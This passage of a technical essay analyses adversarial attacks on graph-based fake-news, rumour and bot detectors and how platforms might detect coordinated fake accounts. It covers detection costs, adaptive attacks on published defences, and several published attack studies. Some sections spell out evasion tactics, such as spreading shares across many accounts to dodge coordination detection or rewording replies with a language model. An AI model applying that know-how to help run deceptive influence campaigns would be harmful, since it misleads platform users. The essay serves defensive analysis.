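$$\max_{a \in S_1 \cap S_2} f(a) \;\le\; \min\Big(\max_{a \in S_1} f(a),\; \max_{a \in S_2} f(a)\Big)$$

An attack that must pass two detection tests can do no more damage than the best attack that must pass only the stricter one, and may do much less. On the Reddit graph, for instance, neither kind of camouflage was best against both GNNGuard and the anomaly detectors. But each additional test also produces false alarms.

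### What detection costs the defender

Suppose a platform has 1,000,000 replies, of which attackers injected 1,000. A detector has 90% recall, which means that it flags 90% of the injected replies, and it wrongly flags 1% of the genuine ones. It therefore flags 900 injected and 9,990 genuine replies, or 10,890 in total. Only 8.3% of the flagged replies are injected. In general, this share, the precision, is

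$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of all replies that attackers injected, $R$ the recall and $F$ the false-alarm rate. At one minute per reply, moderators would need about 180 hours to check everything the detector flagged.

If better camouflage reduces recall from 90% to 30%, the detector misses 700 of 1,000 injected replies instead of 100. It still raises 9,990 false alarms, so its precision falls from 8.3% to 2.9%.

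The defender can choose a stricter or looser threshold. The table assumes that the scores of genuine and injected replies follow two bell curves of equal width, spaced so that the detector matches the performance above at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

| False-alarm rate | Injected replies flagged | Genuine replies flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 975 | 49,950 | 1.9% |
| 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% |
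| 0.1% | 698 | 999 | 41% |
| 0.01% | 456 | 100 | 82% |

The right threshold depends on what happens to flagged replies. If the rumour detector only gives them less weight, 9,990 false alarms among a million replies may be tolerable, provided they aren't concentrated in a few conversations. But if flagged replies are deleted automatically, even the threshold in the last row would silence 100 genuine users.

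A threshold that misses many injected replies can still stop an attack that needs several of them. In the last row, each injected reply has a 54% chance of getting through. If detections are independent, an attack that needs two replies has a 30% chance of getting both through, and one that needs five has a 5% chance of getting them all through. The attacker can add spare replies, but these use more of the budget. Replies that resemble each other are likely to pass or fail together, which would make these estimates too low.

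Combining two tests involves a similar choice. Suppose both have 90% recall and 1% false alarms, and their errors are independent. If the defender acts when either test raises an alarm, recall rises to 99% but precision falls to 4.7%. If the defender acts only when both do, recall is 81% and precision is 89%. The second rule produces far fewer false alarms, but it is easier to evade because an attacker needs to get past only one of the tests.

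To retrain the detector, the defender needs labelled examples of attacks. If the defender labelled all 10,890 flagged replies as attacks, the training data would include eleven mislabelled genuine replies for each injected one. Moderators would have to check the labels first, and even then the examples would include only attacks that the detector already catches. The 100 attacks it missed would be the most useful examples, but random checks would rarely find one because only about one in 9,900 unflagged replies is injected.

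Defenders can instead generate attack links and train a detector to tell them from the original ones, a proposal described in *GPromptShield* (2026). They then don't have to choose a single property, such as similarity, by hand. The detector's success still depends on whether the generated attacks resemble those a real attacker would use.

### Why a fixed public test invites adaptive attacks

Many defences filter out links that have a property observed in one known attack, such as connecting dissimilar nodes. An attacker who reads the paper describing the defence can choose links that pass the filter. Mujkanovic and colleagues tested how much protection remains when an attacker does this.

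One study sorted 49 published defences into categories and chose seven popular ones to represent them. It tested each defence against adaptive attacks, designed with full knowledge of the model, the data and the defence, and against ordinary attacks developed on an undefended model. Robustness scores, which cover a range of attack budgets, were 40% lower on average under the adaptive attacks. When the attacker targeted the whole test set, almost half of the defences did worse than an undefended graph convolutional network.

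A first working attack on Jaccard-GCN, a defense that deletes links between nodes with few features in common, took about half an hour of work. An attack on SVD-GCN, which keeps only the broad pattern of links in the graph, took about three days. SVD-GCN's accuracy on Cora-ML then fell below 24% when the attacker could change 2% of the links.

The most effective attack also differed between defences. Adding links to well-connected nodes worked particularly well against SVD-GCN, while deleting links was unusually effective against GNNGuard and two other defences. GNNGuard checks for suspicious neighbours, and deleting a link doesn't add any. In a reply tree, however, a deleted link would leave a different kind of evidence, because it breaks the tree.

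Mujkanovic and colleagues published their altered graphs as a quick test for new defences. A defence that fails on any of them is not robust in the worst case, but passing is only weak evidence of robustness. They point out that SVD-GCN would have partly passed if the collection had not included the graphs designed against it. A public benchmark can therefore make defences look robust when they withstand its particular attacks but fail against new ones.

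Later results favour defences more, but they concern a different kind of attacker. In the benchmark by Ngo and colleagues, GNNGuard reduced Nettack's success on Cora from 29.6% to 6.8% in an evasion attack with one change. With GNNGuard in place, none of the seven attacks succeeded more than 8.4% of the time. One of them, PR-BCD, worked about equally well whether the researchers optimised it on the defended model or on a stand-in.

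However, Ngo and colleagues did not test attacks designed to get around a defence's central mechanism. They argue that in practice neither side knows the other's method, which is reasonable for a platform with an unpublished detector and attackers who can't test it often. For a platform that runs a published filter with its standard settings, the estimates by Mujkanovic and colleagues are the better guide. Even an unpublished detector becomes less secret as attackers learn which of their posts the platform removes.

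Ngo and colleagues found that many papers test too few well-connected nodes, which are harder to attack, and so overstate how strong attacks are. For the same reason, these papers may understate how many extra nodes an attacker needs to avoid detection. If the target in the two-feature example had 19 neighbours instead of three, an attacker who ignored the filter would need four nodes with (−0.6, 0.8), while one who used nodes with (0.2, 0.98) to get past it would need ten. Stealth would then require six extra nodes instead of one.

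## What platforms can see beyond the graph

Most tests of stealth use only benchmark data, usually links and features that researchers computed from public posts. A platform also records when each account opened, which device its owner used and what else the account did that day. An attack can therefore pass every test in an experiment and still be easy for a platform to detect.

In the example tree, the injected reply n1 is an ordinary leaf. But the platform may know that its author opened the account an hour earlier, on a phone that forty other new accounts have also used.

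### Signals that benchmarks leave out

| Signal | What may look suspicious | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Account age and history | Many accounts opened in the same week, or silent for years until now | A news event attracts new users |
| Posting times | Replies within seconds of each other or at fixed intervals | Breaking news, scheduled posts |
| Devices and network addresses | Dozens of accounts on one phone or address | Families, offices, mobile networks |
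| Wording | Nearly identical text from different accounts | Slogans, quotations, jokes |
| Activity across conversations | The same accounts meeting in many unrelated threads | Fan groups, campaigners |

None of these signals is strong evidence alone, but together they can be. Suppose attackers wrote one reply in 1,000. Suppose also that injected replies are ten times as likely as genuine ones to come from new accounts, five times as likely to appear in bursts of posting, and twenty times as likely to be near-copies of other replies. If the signals are independent, a reply with all three has about a 50% chance of being injected. The true chance would probably be lower because real signals overlap. Breaking news, for example, attracts new users and causes bursts of posting at the same time.

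Attackers can fake some signals more easily than others. They can easily reword a reply fifty times with a language model. Spreading fifty replies over a day instead of ten minutes hides the burst, but the detector may then flag the rumour before most of them arrive. Attackers cannot backdate a new account, so they have to buy or steal old ones.

The attacker also can't see all the signals. Wang and colleagues give their attacker the whole sharing graph on the grounds that social media information is publicly accessible. Login addresses and device records aren't public, so an attacker can't optimise an attack against them in the same way. Outside researchers can't test them either, which partly explains why experiments leave them out.

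### Building a second graph from coordination

Coordination detection looks for accounts that behave too much alike. It builds a new graph that links accounts that did many of the same things, such as sharing the same stories, using the same device or posting the same text within a minute of each other. This graph ignores who follows or replies to whom.

Matching actions should count for more if they are rare. One common way to do this gives action $k$ the weight $w_k = \ln(M/m_k)$, where $M$ is the number of accounts and $m_k$ the number that took the action. If $A_i$ is the set of actions by account $i$, the similarity of two accounts is

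$$\text{sim}(i,j) = \frac{\sum_{k \in A_i \cap A_j} w_k^2}{\sqrt{\sum_{k \in A_i} w_k^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{k \in A_j} w_k^2}}$$

Suppose that three of 1,000 accounts, A, B and C, each shared three stories. All three accounts shared a popular story that 500 accounts shared in total. Their other stories are obscure, with ten sharers each. A and B have one obscure story in common, while A and C have none. Without weights, the similarity is 0.67 for A and B and 0.33 for A and C. With weights, it is 0.51 and 0.01, so the popular story hardly affects the similarity.

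The defender then links all pairs of accounts above a threshold and looks for connected groups. Accounts that seem plausible individually can stand out here because the evidence comes from the pairs. Torres-Lugo and colleagues similarly searched Twitter's deletion records for connected groups of accounts that had repeatedly unliked the same tweets.

The threshold has to allow for coincidence because there are so many pairs of accounts. If a million accounts each shared 20 of 10,000 stories at random, about 140 pairs would have at least five stories in common, but a pair with ten in common would be almost impossible. Real people don't choose at random, so matches are much more frequent than this, especially among people with the same interests. A fan club can look as coordinated as a bot network, so someone still has to decide whether the coordination the method finds is deceptive.

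An attacker can use more accounts to avoid having the same pair share many stories. Suppose a campaign wants five controlled accounts to share each of 100 false stories. Using the same five every time requires the fewest accounts, but every pair then shares all 100 stories. If no pair may share more than one story, the campaign needs at least 46 accounts, because each story uses 10 pairs, for a total of 1,000, and 45 accounts form only 990. With exactly 46, nearly every possible pair would share a story, and a defender who looks for dense groups could still find them. With 500 accounts that each share one story, no pair would repeat, but the attacker would have to make all 500 differ in age, device and timing.

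### Five attacks that use only controlled accounts

Some researchers have tried to make their attacks realistic by letting the attacker act only through certain accounts. In their 2022 work on rumour detectors, Lyu and colleagues train an attack called AdRumor-RL by trial and error. The attacker controls a random 20% of the authors in the training data, together with their messages. The graph also contains comments, but every link the attacker adds represents one controlled account reposting another's message.

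Wang and colleagues simulate three kinds of fraudulent account: bots, which are cheap but have little influence; cyborgs, which people and software run together; and crowd workers, who are paid people with established profiles. Each kind has its own learning program, and the three programs cooperate. In a direct attack, the accounts share the target story. In an indirect attack, accounts that have already shared it then share other stories, which changes what a GNN aggregates around the target.

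GAFSI, the attack in *A General Black-box Adversarial Attack on Graph-based Fake News Detectors*, is designed to work without knowing what kind of graph the detector builds. It adds posts to the record of who shared what, so the changes appear in both sharing graphs and propagation trees. It first chooses influential accounts, then selects a message for each to share and copies text from an existing post.

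*Robustness Evaluation of Graph-based News Detection Using Network Structural Information* (Zeng, Peng and Li, 2025) introduced SI2AF, an attack that groups accounts and stories that often interact into communities. To protect a false story, the attacker's accounts may share that story, genuine stories in the same community, or other false stories there.

*ROBCTRL* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on bot detectors. The attacker controls 100 simple automated accounts, 50 cyborgs and 50 imitations of real users. A diffusion model, which learns to reconstruct data after adding random noise, creates the imitations by slightly altering the features of genuine accounts. The attacker can only add links between controlled accounts and targets.

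| Study | Accounts under control | Limit on the attack | Test of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyu and colleagues | 20% of authors in the training data | 20 to 80 new links | None in the main experiments |
| Wang and colleagues | 170 on Politifact, 1,600 on Gossipcop | 1 new share per bot, 3 per cyborg, 5 per crowd worker | None |
| GAFSI | Chosen from a controllable set | As many new posts as the story has sharers | None |
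| Zeng and colleagues | Same numbers as Wang and colleagues | Formal limit on accounts only | None |
| Yang and colleagues | 200 | 0.35% to 15% more links in the main tests | Statistics of the whole graph |

### How strong are they?

Lyu and colleagues measure an attack's success by how far it lowers a score, which is high when the detector ranks influential rumours near the top of its list of suspects. On a Twitter dataset, 30 new links lowered the score from 63.5 to 38.3. A much simpler rule, which started with the most influential rumours, achieved about three-quarters of this reduction. On Weibo, 80 links lowered the score only from 58.7 to 53.2.

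In the indirect attack by Wang and colleagues, a standard graph convolutional network (GCN) misclassified 92% of the targeted false stories on Politifact, compared with 45% when the attacker added shares at random. GAT, a GNN that learns how much weight to give each neighbour, misclassified 33%, and GraphSAGE, another GNN, misclassified 28%. Some of these errors would have happened without the attack, because these rates count every misclassified target and the models were only 80% to 87% accurate beforehand.

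GAFSI raised BiGCN's error rate on false stories from 21% to 91% on Politifact and from 4% to 63% on Gossipcop. The attack depended on the choice of text. In a separate test on Politifact, BiGCN misclassified 12% of stories before the attack, 20% after the attacker copied random posts and 91% after the attacker copied carefully chosen ones. Placement mattered less. Against another GCN-based detector on the same data, sharing the story itself succeeded 79% of the time, compared with 84% for optimised placement.

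These success rates depend heavily on the experimental setup. Zeng and colleagues retested both earlier attacks with the same numbers of accounts as Wang's experiments. The table shows the share of false Politifact stories that each detector misclassified.

| Attack | Detector | Original paper | Zeng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | GAT | 33% | 30% |
| Wang and colleagues | GraphSAGE | 28% | 35% |
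| Wang and colleagues | GCN | 92% | 21% |
| GAFSI | GCN | 100% | 28% |
| GAFSI | BiGCN | 91% | 19% |

Different budgets may explain much of the gap for GAFSI, but probably not the drop from 92% to 21% for Wang's attack on the GCN. SI2AF succeeded 28% to 41% of the time on these stories, depending on the detector, and did better than the older attacks in every case.

The results for bot detectors vary just as much. On Cresci-15, a graph of 5,301 accounts, the attack by Yang and colleagues reduced the accuracy of six detectors from 92–95% to 45–63%. Bots make up 63% of that dataset, so labelling every account a bot would have been about as accurate or more so. On MGTAB, which has 1.7 million links between about 10,000 accounts, the losses were between 0.2 and 6.6 percentage points. In a later experiment in the same paper, which used a refined version of the attack, the average loss on MGTAB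 was 15.5 points, so neither MGTAB result seems very reliable.

Popular stories are harder to attack. Using a fixed number of crowd workers, Wang and colleagues made the GCN misclassify 30% of false Politifact stories with fewer than ten sharers, but only 6% of those with at least 100. Attackers have good reason to act early, before a story spreads widely. Acting early also leaves the platform less activity to examine, although a burst of new accounts should be easier to spot around a story with five sharers than around one with 5,000.

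### Small budgets are not the same as stealth

Only Yang and colleagues measured how visible their attack was, and they used the kind of statistics that adaptive attackers can evade while giving up almost nothing. They compared average degree, clustering, path length and several other properties before and after the attack, and concluded that the attacked graphs remained very similar to the originals. In their own results for Cresci-15, however, the largest connected group of accounts grew by 39%, from 1,275 to 1,778, which suggests otherwise.

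The controlled accounts would be easier to spot than changes in the overall graph. On TwiBot-20, a graph of about 230,000 accounts, the attack's budget was 4% of the links. That allows about 9,100 new links, or about 46 for each of the 200 controlled accounts, while the average account has two. The labelled accounts may well have more than two, but a platform that counts new links per account would have a good chance of noticing the increase. The paper recommends moving from individual to group-level detection but doesn't test it.

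GAFSI's budget equals the number of people who originally shared the story, so the attack doubles the story's apparent audience. If its data match the retweet trees that Foth and colleagues used, an average Politifact story would gain about 130 posts. Each controlled account posts only once, so its posting volume is unremarkable, but the text is an exact copy of an earlier post. A search for duplicates would find all of these copies, along with many that are unrelated to the attack. The paper leaves "a more imperceptible attack" to future work.

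Wang and colleagues assume that indirect attacks are better at evading detection because they don't touch the target story. But indirect attacks are less successful against some detectors. When the researchers used accounts with a good sharing history on stories with few sharers, direct attacks were 82% more successful than indirect ones against GAT on Politifact. Direct attacks did worse against GCN and GraphSAGE, so avoiding the target there wouldn't reduce the attacker's success. The researchers advise platforms to watch the other activities of accounts that share a story, including accounts that seem trustworthy. This is sensible, but they don't measure how many attacks it would catch.

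SI2AF may be more exposed to coordination detection than the attacks it outperforms. Its accounts concentrate on a community of related stories, so they are likely to appear on the same stories repeatedly, but so are ordinary users with shared interests. Zeng and colleagues can't settle the question with their data because they don't model how genuine users behave during the attack. They do show that retraining the detector on attacked graphs reduces the damage by about 42% on average, though this doesn't identify any of the attacking accounts.

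The biggest obstacle to testing stealth in these experiments is the source of the controlled accounts. Wang and colleagues represent new bots with randomly chosen users who had shared a single story, and crowd workers with users who had shared more than 20 stories, all true. Many of these users are presumably ordinary people whose accounts have real histories, real devices and independent habits, so even a defender with full platform data would find nothing suspicious about them before the attack. Real fraudulent accounts would have to imitate these traits.

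Simulated budgets also ignore how likely a platform is to remove an account. On TwiBot-20, the attack by Yang and colleagues lowered GAT's accuracy from 85.5% to 59.5% with simple automated accounts alone, and to 54.1% with all three kinds. The simple accounts caused most of the drop, but they have little personal information and few connections, so a platform would probably remove them first. A realistic experiment would remove some accounts during the attack and measure the effect of those that remain.

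Learning an attack on a live platform could be conspicuous. AdRumor-RL trains for 1,000 rounds of 80 links each and receives feedback from the detector after every link, so the attacker tries 80,000 links to learn how to place 80. An attacker who trained on a private copy of the detector would avoid this exposure.

### Evidence from real campaigns

Studies of real campaigns can test signals that simulations leave out, such as the deletion times that exposed the fake Turkish trends studied by Elmas and colleagues. Those bots wrote random dictionary words, so the case is weak evidence about accounts that use current language models. These models should weaken signals that depend on text and make it easier to give an account a believable posting history. They do less to hide shared devices or common targets. If a campaign needs many accounts to support the same story within an hour, some coordination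 will remain, however well written the posts are.

Companies that provide language models can see a different part of a campaign than platforms can. A provider may notice one customer requesting hundreds of replies in different voices, while the platform sees posts from apparently unrelated people. The provider usually can't see how those replies spread, so each company would have only part of the evidence. An attacker who runs an openly available model on private computers leaves no record with a provider.

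Public reports about influence operations have a selection effect because they include only campaigns that someone caught. Suppose there are 60 crude campaigns and 40 careful ones, and investigators catch 80% of the crude ones and 10% of the careful ones. They would then know of 48 crude campaigns and four careful ones. Careful campaigns would be 40% of the total but only about 8% of the known cases, and readers might conclude that nearly all attackers make obvious mistakes. The same problem affects claims about which signals work. If investigators search for synchronised posting, most of the campaigns they find will have posted in sync.

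Comparing the results of two independent detection methods can give a rough estimate of how many campaigns both missed. Suppose one method finds 60 campaigns, another finds 50, and 30 appear on both lists. The second method found half of the first method's campaigns. If it also found half of all campaigns, its 50 imply a total of about 100. Together the methods found 80, which leaves about 20 undiscovered. But this works only if a campaign that escapes one method is no more likely to escape the other. Careful attackers probably evade both, in which case the estimate is too low.

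A platform could measure its detection rate more directly by running a controlled test. Staff would create accounts, give them different histories and devices, and use them to imitate a known attack in a closed copy of the network or on harmless test posts. Investigators who didn't know which accounts were planted would then try to find them. Because the platform would know every planted account, it could count the misses as well as the catches. The result would apply only to the kinds of attack the staff thought to imitate.
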